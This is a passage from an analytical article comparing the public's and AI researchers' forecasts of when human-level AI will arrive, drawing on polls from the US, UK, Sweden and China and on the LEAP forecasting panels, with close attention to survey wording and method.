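If we set that problem aside, the outcome will be stronger evidence if machines have passed the milestone by 2030 than if they haven't. The public gave the milestone at least a 54% chance of being passed by then, and the researchers surveyed in 2019 gave it 5%, so passing it would favour the public's forecast by more than ten to one. If machines haven't passed it, the result would favour the researchers' forecast by about two to one, since they gave that outcome a 95% chance and the public gave it at most 46%. The public's forecast is close to even odds, so it can't be badly wrong either way. The forecast that could prove most wrong is that of the 7% of Americans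 who said in 2018 that HLMI by 2028 was more than 95% likely.

Researchers have meanwhile moved towards the public. The date by which they expect AI to be able to do every task, as measured by ESPAI, has moved more than half of the way from 2061 to 2026. This makes the public's answer look less odd than it did in 2019, when the *Forecasting AI Progress* team knew of no pooled survey forecast that put human-level AI before 2030. The shift is not evidence that the public knew something, because people who answer "fifty-fifty" to a question about the next ten years will seem to have predicted well whenever a technology speeds up.

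### A milestone on which the two groups agree

The public does not give earlier dates than experts for every milestone. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", which covers perceptions, such as seeing, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. Subjective experience is a different milestone from human-level ability, since an AI system might have either one without the other.

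The team drew the researchers from the authors of papers at leading AI venues in 2022. Its invitations reached 9,407 people and mentioned only that the survey concerned AI. Just 6.2% ended up in the sample, even with a $50 reward. The public sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and matched the country on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each person had one of two formats for the dates, and everyone also gave the chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. The medians were:

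| Question about AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Chance that it never exists | 10% | 25% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between researchers and the public (p = 0.383). If the two populations had identical views, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about 38% of the time.

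A result like that can't prove that the two groups agree, and people with no better answer might choose 2050 because it is a round number. But the spread of answers also matches. Among people who named a year for even odds, the middle half of answers in both groups ran from 2034 to 2100. A gap of 22 or 34 years, as in the studies of human-level AI, should have been visible.

The groups did differ on whether machines would ever have feelings. The public's median chance of "never" was 25%, compared with 10% for researchers, a statistically solid difference. Consistent with this, the typical member of the public gave a lower chance than the typical researcher for 2100, though slightly higher chances for 2024 and 2034.

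People who named years couldn't express that doubt because they couldn't enter "never" as a date. The public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, yet someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently give the event more than a 75% chance by any year. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the format may have made the dates earlier. If a poll had asked only for a year, the public would have seemed slightly more confident than the experts, even though it was more doubtful that the event would ever happen.

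This kind of doubt may extend beyond subjective experience. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a survey in which experts rated most projections about AI as more probable than the public did, but some as markedly less probable. Those ratings give no dates, so they don't contradict Walsh or Zhang and Dafoe. People can think a development is less likely than experts do and still choose an earlier year when they have to give one.

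It is harder to say why the gap in dates disappears for subjective experience. AI researchers know more than other people about what machines can do, but predicting when a machine will have subjective experience also requires a view of what produces it. Dreksler and colleagues point out that philosophers of mind and neuroscientists have theories of this that technical researchers may lack, so both groups may lack the relevant expertise. Timing could also matter. The fieldwork took place in 2024, after researchers had moved their dates for human-level AI earlier, and the gap on that milestone may also have shrunk by then. A survey that asked both groups to date both milestones would help separate these explanations.

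The public may also see the two milestones as more closely tied than researchers do. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. None of the abilities on the list needed it in the view of most researchers. Someone who shares the public's view and expects machines with subjective experience around 2050 should not expect machines to do *every* job much before then. But Zhang and Dafoe asked about "almost all" tasks, which allows a few exceptions, so the same person could consistently have told them that HLMI was likely by 2028.

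Dreksler and colleagues also asked each group to guess the other's answer. Among those who named years, the researchers' median guess was that the public would see a 50% chance of feeling machines by 2040, and the public's median guess was that researchers would say 2035. Both groups had actually said 2050.

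## Polls in the United States and the United Kingdom that ask for a date

Most national polls have no matching sample of experts, so their dates have to be compared with researchers' forecasts from other surveys. Differences in wording and format are therefore harder to rule out than in the surveys by Walsh or by Dreksler and colleagues. But the polls have samples that resemble a whole country, and one pollster asked the same question in two countries two years in a row.

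Most of the polls described here date from 2023 and 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release. Opinion may have changed a lot by late 2026.

### AGI in two years, human-level AI in five

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) of US adults. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes its first three waves. Only the third, a supplementary survey of 1,099 people between May and July 2023, asked when AGI would arrive. The researchers recruited respondents through commercial online panels, balanced the sample against census figures for age, gender, ethnicity, income and education, and removed anyone who failed an attention check.

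The question began "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that", followed by the milestone. Respondents could enter a number, say that it had already happened, or say that it never would. Counted from 2023, the median answers were two years for the first AGI (2025) and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (2028). ESPAI's date that year for AI that could do every task was 2047.

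Anthis and colleagues left out people who answered "never". They explain how they handled "already" answers for a question in the same format about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. In the main 2023 survey, 20% said that sentient AI already existed and 10% said that it never would. Among those who expected it in the future, the median was ten years. Including the "already" group as zero years lowered the median to five. If the team had also included the "never" group, placed after every date, the median would have been between five and ten years.

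The estimated date for AGI is three years earlier than the one for human-level AI, which is odd because people in the field often treat the two as the same thing. The same respondents dated both, so the gap can't come from a difference between samples. The most likely reason is that the Sentience Institute defined neither term for them. It explained "sentience" and "large language models" on every page where they appeared, but chose to rely on people's own understanding of AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence so that later surveys would have a baseline.

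People who have never come across the phrase "artificial general intelligence" can only go by the ordinary meaning of the words. "General" may suggest a machine that can do many different things, and in 2023 a chatbot that wrote poems and explained tax rules could seem to qualify. "Human-level" implies a comparison with a person, which is a stricter standard. If this difference led more people to answer "already" for AGI than for human-level AI, that would be enough to lower the AGI median. This explanation is a guess, because the Sentience Institute did not ask respondents what they took the terms to mean.

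Forecasters' dates can also come out in a strange order. According to the Sentience Institute, Metaculus users at the end of 2023 expected a "weakly general" AI system in October 2026, superintelligence two years after that, and AGI in August 2032. On those dates, superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI, though no single user necessarily held all three views.

The date question in AIMS also had no "not sure" option, and the answers about sentient AI suggest that this makes a large difference. When the main 2023 survey asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes, 38.0% were not sure and 23.8% said no. Yet on the date question, 90% either gave a number of years or said that sentient AI already existed. At least half the sample therefore gave one of these answers without having said that sentient AI was possible. Anthis and colleagues warn that the two questions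 are not directly comparable, partly because of the missing option. Many of the answers about AGI were probably similar guesses.

The rest of the questionnaire may also have affected the answers. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that most of their questions concern sentient AI, that a general-purpose survey might have produced different results, and that just asking about a subject can suggest that researchers take it seriously.

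### An AI "as smart as a human"

In March 2023, a few weeks before the AIMS supplement, the polling company Public First (2023) surveyed 2,052 US adults online. It weighted the results by age, gender, race, education and state. It asked when an AI "as smart as a human" was likely to be first developed, and specified that the AI could be "either a computer program or a robot". Respondents chose from a list that included "don't know".

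| Answer | Share of US adults, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| It has already happened | 28% |
| 2023–2029 | 14% |
| 2030–2039 | 14% |
| 2040–2049 | 7% |
| 2050–2059 | 6% |
| 2060–2099 | 3% |
| 2100 or later | 1% |
| Never | 9% |
| Don't know | 17% |

Respondents chose "already" twice as often as any other date. Including the next two rows, 56% thought such an AI already existed or expected one by the end of the 2030s.

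Public First's account of these results contains a mistake. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) write in the summary of *What does the public think about AI?* that Americans "on average" expected human-level AI in 2023–2029 and that 28% thought it had already happened. Later in the report, they give 2030–2039 and 21%. The data tables confirm the 28%. The 2030–2039 and 21% figures are the British results, and the passage uses the same words as the company's UK report, so someone probably copied it without changing the numbers.

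The "average" of 2023–2029 is only just consistent with the 56%. Some 42% of the sample chose "already" or a date before 2030, which is barely more than half of the 83% who gave an answer other than "don't know". If that share had been one or two percentage points lower, the average would have fallen in the 2030s. It did fall in the 2030s among men, but in the 2020s among women, because 32% of women and 24% of men thought such an AI already existed.

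We can estimate a year by assuming that answers are spread evenly within each band. The estimate depends heavily on whose answers we count.

| People included | Middle answer |
|---|---|
| Everyone with an opinion | 2029 |
| Everyone with an opinion except "never" | 2027 |
| Everyone with an opinion except "already" | 2039 |
| Only people who named a future date | 2036 |

The second row follows the method of the AIMS survey, and its date of 2027 is only a year earlier than the AIMS date for human-level AI. The two surveys used different panels, wording and ways of answering, so their agreement is good evidence that the early dates don't just result from the design of one questionnaire. It also makes the 2025 date for AGI look like an outlier, which fits the idea that people misunderstood the term.

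Among Americans who thought that no AI was yet as smart as a human (third row), the middle answer was 2039, ten years later than for everyone with an opinion. Neither date is the "true" one, but comparing them separates disagreement with researchers about what AI could do in 2023 from disagreement about how fast it will improve. People who thought AI was already as smart as a human made the overall American date much earlier.

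People who answered "already" seem to have meant it. When Public First later asked which creature's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI at the time, 29% chose an adult human, 13% a monkey and 10% a dog, while 30% didn't know.

But earlier parts of the questionnaire may have encouraged such answers. Public First had described AI as computers doing tasks that "would normally need a human", a definition that already puts AI close to human level. In the published tables, the date question comes right after nine imagined news stories from the next five years. One is about a factory run entirely by robots, and the last is about a chatbot that claims to be conscious and asks for its freedom. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had just been picturing rapid progress.

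Age and education made little difference to the dates people chose. Among people aged 65 or over, 46% chose "already" or a date before 2040, compared with 62% of those aged 18 to 24, but most of this gap arose because a quarter of the older group answered "don't know", against 5% of the younger group. Among people with an opinion, the shares were 61% and 65%. Graduates were less likely than others to say "already" (23% against 30%), but the difference was only three points when all dates up to the end of the 2030s were counted. The share choosing "already" or a date before 2040 was 57% among both Republicans and Democrats.

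### Britons and Americans

Public First asked 2,003 UK adults the same question in the same month. The median answer was 2030–2039, and 21% thought such an AI already existed (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). The company repeated the question in both countries in 2024. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) report the American figures in *What does the public think about AI?*, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, reports the British ones.

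| Poll | Already happened | From then until 2039 | Total by end of 2039 | Later, never or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | 28% | 28% | 56% | 44% |
| US, 2024 | 28% | 27% | 55% | 45% |
| UK, 2023 | 21% | 28% | 49% | 51% |
| UK, 2024 | 20% | 27% | 47% | 53% |

The second column of figures is the third minus the first. Nearly the same share of Americans and Britons expected the milestone between the time of the poll and 2039, so nearly all of the gap between the countries comes from people who thought it had already happened. With about 2,000 people in each sample in 2023, a seven-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

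When Public First asked which creature was closest in intelligence to the most advanced AI, 29% of Americans and 27% of Britons chose an adult human. The two publics may have rated the AI systems of the day about equally but had different standards for "as smart as a human".

Like the American median, the British one depends on which respondents are counted. Fewer than half of British adults chose "already" or a date before 2040, so the median can fall in the 2030s only if Public First excluded some of the people who gave no date. It probably dropped the "don't know" answers, as it seems to have done for the United States.

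Press releases can make such figures sound more dramatic. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) described the 47% as the share of UK residents who believe that AI "could achieve human-level intelligence by the 2030s". A reader could take this to mean by 2030, which is ten years too early. "Could" is also weaker than the wording of the question, which was about when such an AI was likely. Nearly half of the 47% thought this had already happened.

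In 2024 Public First added a question about an AI with at least ten times human intelligence. Fewer people said that this already existed, somewhat more said that it never would, and about half expected it by the end of the 2040s. People therefore gave later dates for a much more intelligent machine when the question specified how intelligent it had to be. In AIMS, which did not explain the difference, the estimate was five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. These estimates may also match partly because people tend to type round numbers.

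The Future of Life Institute (2025) likewise asked Americans about two levels, which it called "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. It also tested their knowledge of current systems, and just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive humans. People have to make judgements like this to decide whether AI has already matched humans.

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for Data Innovation is a neutral sponsor. The institute led the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Its poll asked whether advanced AI would harm humanity if developed "without proper safeguards", and half of Americans thought serious harm very likely. In his foreword to the 2024 US report, the Center's director, Daniel Castro, complains that AI and the companies behind it are "regularly vilified in the media". His views are unlikely to have affected the dates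 people gave, because Public First had already asked the same question in 2023 and got almost the same answers.

### Does the public agree with prediction markets?

In their 2024 report on the United States, Dupont and colleagues conclude that the public is "roughly aligned with prediction markets", where the 2030s are also the most likely time for human-level AI. The British report makes the same claim. A year earlier, the company said that Britons agreed with the markets, but it said in one place that Americans agreed with them and in another that Americans expected human-level AI sooner than the markets did.

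None of these reports names a prediction market, so Metaculus is the obvious one to check, although its users don't bet money. At the end of 2023, its forecast for AGI was August 2032. The median American answer that year was about 2029, and the median British answer was in the 2030s. By this comparison, the claim is fair for the United Kingdom and slightly overstated for the United States.

The claim looks weaker when we consider more than the middle answer. In 2023 only 14% of the American public chose the 2030s, half as many as chose "already". Metaculus users were forecasting an event that had not yet happened, so it is better to compare them with members of the public who also thought it had not happened, including those who thought it never would. That group's middle answer was 2039, about seven years later than the Metaculus date. The apparent agreement comes from combining a large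 group who thought the milestone had passed with another group who were more cautious than the forecasters.

The Sentience Institute gives two dates, March and October 2026, for Metaculus's forecast at the end of 2023 on its easier "weakly general" question. Both are close to the AIMS date for AGI and several years earlier than the middle answer in either of Public First's 2023 polls. On another of its easier questions, Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. But a machine could meet that test by fooling three judges in a conversation, and the Sentience Institute points out that if people ran the test fifty times, one easily persuaded set of judges would be enough.

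### Beside the researchers' dates

ESPAI gives an expert figure for both years. The next table sets the 2023 polls beside its 2023 date for every task.

| Poll in 2023 | Public's middle answer | Researchers' date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, AGI | 2025 | 2047 | 22 |
| AIMS, human-level AI | 2028 | 2047 | 19 |
| Public First, US | 2029 | 2047 | 18 |
| Public First, UK | 2030–2039 | 2047 | 8–17 |

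The public expected the milestone earlier in every row. By 2024 the gap had probably narrowed, mostly because the researchers' date had moved earlier. Public First's 2024 figures were almost the same as the year before, which suggests the median American answer was still around 2029. By December 2024 the researchers' date was 2042, which would leave a gap of about 13 years in the United States.

When Public First published its 2023 reports, the latest expert date was still 2059, from the previous round of ESPAI. Britons expected human-level AI 20 to 29 years earlier than that. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again seven months after Public First's fieldwork, and the gap narrowed by twelve years solely because the researchers' new date was earlier.

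The polls also asked for a single year or range of years, while ESPAI asked about probabilities. Someone who thinks human-level AI is most likely to arrive in the 2030s may still see less than a 50% chance of it arriving by the end of that decade, so the public dates may be slightly too early to compare fairly with ESPAI's.

Answers to Public First's 2024 questions about work suggest a larger problem, which is that the two groups were not giving dates for the same thing. On average, Americans rated the chance that an AI could do their own job as well as they could within 20 years, or by 2044, at 4.7 out of 10, and Britons rated it at 4.3. Both publics were less convinced that AI could replace scientists, doctors, actors and musicians by then than that it could replace programmers or factory workers. Yet 55% of Americans thought that an AI as smart as a human already existed or would exist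 by 2039.

Someone can hold both views if they think a machine could be as smart as a person and still be unable to do that person's job, because it might lack hands or nobody might trust it with patients. Many of the people who told Public First that human-level AI existed in 2023 would surely have given a later date for ESPAI's harder milestone. The gaps of 18 or 19 years therefore overstate how far Americans and researchers disagreed about when the same machine would arrive. Measuring the overstatement would require asking a sample of AI researchers Public First's question.

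## Polls in Sweden and other countries

Most Americans and about half of Britons told Public First that human-level AI already existed or would arrive by the end of the 2030s. Fors Connolly and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 1,026 adults in Sweden between 24 June and 21 October 2024, and most said it would never come.

The questionnaire asked respondents whether each of six possible results of AI development "will" or "will not" happen, and asked those who chose "will" when they expected it. It had no "don't know" option. The fifth result was that computers or robots would "perform all types of jobs as well as humans", and the sixth was superintelligent machines that humans cannot control.

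| When it will happen | Machines that do all types of jobs | Superintelligent machines beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| In less than 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

Only about 266 (28.4%) of the 938 people in the jobs column gave a date, so the median is "never" regardless of which dates they chose.

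The median answer among those 266 people falls near the start of the 11–15 year band, or around 2035. Fewer than one in five of the people who expected AGI thought it would take more than 20 years, although the study's abstract says that respondents projected it "beyond 20 years". The dates they gave did not correlate significantly with education, gender, age or self-rated knowledge of AI.

Americans who named a future date in Public First's 2023 poll gave a median of 2036, roughly the same as Swedes who named one. The two countries differ in how many people named no future date, and why. Only 9% of Americans said "never", while 28% said that AI as smart as a human already existed. The Swedish questionnaire had no "already" option, and almost nobody chose the nearest answer, "less than 1 year".

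### Could the missing replies change the result?

With 938 answers, sampling error could shift the 28.4% by about three percentage points either way. Nonresponse is a bigger concern, because three-quarters of the people invited never replied. Half of everyone invited would expect machines that do all jobs only if about 57% of those who didn't reply did, twice the share among those who replied. That seems unlikely, particularly if people interested in AI were more willing to take part, as the team suspects.

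Another 88 people returned the questionnaire but didn't give a complete answer about jobs. Even if all of them were believers, the share would rise to only about 35%. The sample also seems to be older than the country's population, since roughly a third of respondents were 65 or over, and Fors Connolly and colleagues describe no weighting to correct for this. The exact percentages could be off by several points, but correcting for these problems seems very unlikely to turn a majority into a minority.

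### Superintelligence without human-level AI

More respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines (33.9%) than expected machines that can do all types of jobs (28.4%). At least one respondent in twenty must have answered "will" to the first and "will not" to the second. These answers seem contradictory, because a machine intelligent enough to escape human control should also be able to do the work of a cashier or an accountant.

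These answers need not contradict each other. As with Public First's question, people may think a machine can be very clever without being able to do every job, and "all types of jobs" includes plumbing and care work. The phrase "impossible for humans to control" may also make people think of films in which machines take over, without considering whether those machines could do every job.

Almost equal shares of respondents expected the two developments within 20 years, 22.9% for machines that do every job and 23.2% for uncontrollable superintelligence. More people expected superintelligence overall, but nearly all of the difference came from those who placed it more than 20 years away. Swedes seem to have been more willing to accept that machines might become uncontrollable in the distant future than that they would ever do every job.

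Worry about AI may also have influenced the answers. The team used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents by their answers to every question except the one about jobs. Only 11% of the largest group, the "optimists", expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% of the next largest, the "ambivalents". About 70% of the ambivalents also expected mass unemployment and serious harm to democracy. Because the team built the groups from these same answers, the pattern shows only that people with one of these fears tend to have the others. But it is what one would expect if some people had used the superintelligence question to say that AI is dangerous.

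Respondents don't appear to have answered at random. Those who dated both developments tended to put both early or both late, with a correlation of 0.70, the highest for any pair of dates in the survey. The odd answers came in the first step, when people decided whether each development would happen at all. The 28.4% is therefore probably best read as the share who accepted one demanding statement about jobs, rather than the share who think AI will ever be as intelligent as a person.

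### Why Swedes and Americans gave such different answers

The Swedish statement is demanding mainly because of the word "all". In the 2018 survey of Americans reported in *High-level machine intelligence*, the question covered only "almost all" tasks and left out those that law or custom reserves for humans. The Swedish questionnaire had no such exception. A Swede who thought that machines would take over every job except judge had to answer "will not".

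Other answers in the survey suggest that many people did have something like this in mind. About 41% expected AI to cause a very large increase in unemployment, and 28% expected this within ten years, about twice the share who expected machines to do all jobs by then. Even more, 83%, expected AI to lead to major medical breakthroughs. Only 11% of respondents belonged to the group that doubted nearly everything, so most of the 72% who said machines would never do all jobs must have expected AI to have large effects of some kind. When Public First polled Americans, they were also less sure about jobs than about intelligence.

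Fors Connolly and colleagues think their wording may have made people more sceptical. They point out that the wording is closest to the ESPAI question about occupations, for which researchers gave a date of 2116 in 2023. But a Swede who agreed with that date should still have chosen "will" and then "more than 20 years", and only 5.4% did. If the answers are taken literally, most Swedes were more doubtful than researchers were on the question that made them most pessimistic. However, some Swedes may have said "will not" about anything they didn't expect in their own lifetime.

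The yes-or-no step could also have had a large effect, because it counts anyone who thinks the event is possible but unlikely as saying "never". In the 2018 American survey, a person who saw a 40% chance could give that answer. Respondents might also have learned that "will" led to another question and "will not" didn't, so those in a hurry might have chosen "will not". If that had happened often, the share answering "will" should have fallen as the questionnaire went on, but it was higher for the last item than for the one before it.

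Random sampling probably matters less. Polling companies' online panels leave out people who rarely use the internet, and some of the Swedish respondents answered only when a paper form arrived. If these people are more sceptical about AI, a panel would miss some of that scepticism. Fors Connolly and colleagues don't compare the web and paper answers, which would have helped to check this. Still, 72% of Swedes answered "never", compared with 9% of Americans, and a panel would have to be very unusual to produce a difference that large.

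That leaves the possibility that Swedes really do think differently. According to the study, they are among Europe's earliest adopters of new technology, so unfamiliarity with computers is not an obvious explanation. *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), a report by the Swedish think tank Futurion, describes a more recent web survey of 2,013 people, conducted in March 2026. Respondents expected AI to worsen most of Sweden's problems within five years, especially disinformation and unemployment. Healthcare was among the few exceptions. Respondents were more negative than people in five other countries had been in a 2025 study.

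But people can dislike AI without doubting what it can do. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* describes a survey of 21 countries in October and November 2023. It found some of the most negative views in the United States and the United Kingdom, the countries whose polls give early dates. If hostility to AI made people expect it later, Americans should also have given late dates. Futurion didn't ask when human-level AI would arrive, so its poll can't show whether Swedes have changed their minds since 2024.

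The Swedish survey differs from the American ones in all these ways at once, so one study cannot separate these explanations. Asking a random half of a Swedish sample Public First's question and the other half the jobs question would show how much the wording and format matter. Asking Americans the Swedish question would show how much of the difference could be due to nationality.

### Scholars and WeChat users in China

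A Chinese survey did ask for a date, but its sample does not represent the public. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report 1,032 valid answers collected between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT. They posted an open link and shared it on the messaging service WeChat. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other professions.

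Zeng and Sun used "Strong AI" to mean AI that can complete all the tasks humans can, and any superintelligence beyond that. When asked when it would come, respondents most often chose 2050, followed by "after 2120". Altogether, 89% chose a date (including "after 2120"), as did 88% of the AI specialists.

Zeng and Sun compare these percentages with the dates that Walsh's experts gave for a 90% chance of HLMI, and suggest that Chinese scholars may expect Strong AI somewhat later. The comparison doesn't work, because the 89% is a share of people, not a probability. That share also includes everyone who chose "after 2120", so it is the share who thought Strong AI would come at all.

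On that reading, roughly nine in ten people gave a date, even though the definition covered *all* human tasks and was about as demanding as the Swedish one. A demanding definition is therefore not enough to make most respondents say "never". But the contrast with Sweden is weak evidence about Chinese and Swedish public opinion, because many of these respondents were scientists and many presumably opened the link because the subject interested them.

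The Chinese survey had a separate question about whether Strong AI could be achieved. A little over three-quarters of the AI specialists said yes, but 88% gave a date for it, so some apparently gave a date for something they had not said was achievable.

Zeng and Sun surveyed a group of about 60 participants who held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies. They asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach at most by 2030. The AI had to adapt by itself to challenges from its surroundings, so a program that writes good essays would not necessarily qualify. About a fifth of the group said a fruit fly, 16% said a rat, and 5% (three people) said a human. Another 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI by then.

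### Countries where nobody seems to have asked

No survey of when the general public expects human-level AI has turned up for Australia, Germany or Japan, and no representative one has turned up for China. Large international polls tend to cover other topics. The Schwartz Reisman Institute and its partners at the University of Toronto surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including these four. The topics they list include job losses, deepfakes, regulation and ChatGPT use, but not the arrival of human-level AI.

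In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australian adults by text message whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes, up from a fifth in 2023. The answers don't show when people expect human-level AI, because a person could see a risk of extinction from weapons that use much less capable AI, or could expect human-level AI next year and think it harmless.

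Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they reviewed opinion research for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* Their examples of surveys that ask the public to forecast AI's abilities are all American. They concentrated on North America and Europe, so they may have missed work published elsewhere, and they warn against applying their findings to other regions. People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Whether they also expect human-level AI sooner is unknown and can't be inferred from the early dates in American and British polls.

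## Forecasting panels that include members of the public

People in ordinary polls get little or no briefing before estimating when human-level AI will arrive, and they face no penalty for a careless guess. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives its respondents background figures, asks them to explain their answers and offers prizes for accuracy. Under these conditions, the public expects less progress than experts on most questions.

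### A public with practice at forecasting

LEAP runs a survey of five or six questions roughly once a month. Murphy and colleagues describe the participants in the first three waves, in 2025.

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| US public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

The experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Their median therefore covers a broader group than the median in ESPAI, which surveys only AI researchers, although the four groups gave similar forecasts. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the risks of AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who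 replied. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to correct for both imbalances, which barely changed the results.

For the public group, the institute started with about 2,600 people on CloudResearch Connect, a website where people take part in studies for pay, who had all been highly engaged in its earlier weeks-long projects. It then invited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because too few from these groups had joined. Finally, it weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party.

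Those weights can't correct for how the institute found these people. Someone who sticks with a forecasting project for weeks is probably more patient, and more comfortable with percentages, than other people of the same age, income and party. LEAP's public results are a better guide to what careful amateurs expect than to what a typical American would tell a pollster.

The surveys also take more effort to answer than a poll. Respondents see past figures for what they are forecasting and read exact rules for how the institute will decide the outcome. The public's 29 minutes is five or six minutes per question, while the Pew Research Center aims to keep a whole survey to 10 to 15 minutes.

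Not everyone answers every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which was about AI in science, counts 1,022 members of the public, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Later waves have covered subjects such as catastrophes, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and health and life satisfaction, in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

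### Where the public expects less, and where it doesn't

In the first three waves, the public gave lower forecasts than experts on most questions about AI's abilities and use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds two comparisons from Wave 4, which ran in November and December 2025. The table gives median forecasts.

| Question | Level when asked | Experts | US public |
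|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 | 36 gigawatts | 92 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
| Year by which three companies with at most five employees are each worth $10 billion | – | 2032 | 2031 |

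(The 2% for work hours is the figure that respondents saw. A later estimate from the same source was about 4%. The 36 gigawatts is an estimate for 2024.)

The groups overlap more than the medians suggest. In Murphy and colleagues' comparison of randomly paired experts and members of the public, the expert would forecast faster progress 16% more often than by chance, or in about 58 of 100 pairs if we ignore ties. The member of the public would forecast faster progress in the other 42.

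In the first three rows, respondents had a current figure to start from. People who don't follow AI closely may choose a number not far above it, while experts may know how quickly it has been rising. A poll about "human-level" AI provides no such figure, so people have to rely on their impressions of a chatbot or on what they have read. This could help explain why the public expects slower progress than experts do in LEAP but faster progress in the polls.

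The fourth row fits that idea, since the public's date was slightly earlier than the experts'. But the difference is only one year, and another LEAP question, whose answer can't be read off a chart, counts against the idea. The public gave a 22% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while experts gave 32%. The institute could test the idea by hiding the current figures from a random half of its public group.

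### Wave 8 and the missing date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's wave closest in subject to the other surveys ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave the same figure. Assuming the panel does agree, the superforecasters' median year was 2047, while the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

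The main definition compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote to the institute's summary describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, since a machine could outperform nine in ten accountants and still do worse than the best one. If some respondents used the footnote's standard, they probably gave later dates than they would have under the main definition.

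The summary gives no AGI date for the public, and none has been found elsewhere. We therefore can't yet tell from LEAP whether its public participants expect AGI before or after its experts do, which would be the comparison most relevant to the polls.

### Eight hours of software work

The institute did publish the public's answer to a narrower question from the same wave, about the METR time horizon. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. They also forecast the longest horizon, at the same 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

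| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| US public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next eight months, but their dates for reaching 8 hours differed by up to nine years. The public's two medians are hard to reconcile. Rising from 1.5 to 3 hours by December means doubling in about eight months. At that pace, a model would complete the further 1.4 doublings to 8 hours around the end of 2027. The public's median was 2037, which allows about seven years for each further doubling.

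The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, from a doubling about every seven months to one every three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling about every fifteen months. A slowdown could happen, since growth can be limited by money, electricity or ideas. A group's two medians may also come from different people, so perhaps few individuals gave such an odd pair of answers.

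Still, a change from eight months to seven years is so large that many members of the public probably treated the two questions separately. They may have answered the first by adding something to the current figure. For the second, they may have pictured a whole day of skilled office work and picked a year that felt far enough away. The question did not require them to work out what their first answer implied for the second.

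The result is a narrow exception to the pattern in the polls, because it concerns reliable performance on one kind of task and comes from a group of practised volunteers. The institute calls the public's timeline "significantly slower", but its summary does not give a margin of error or the number of people in each group. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, because that many completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8.

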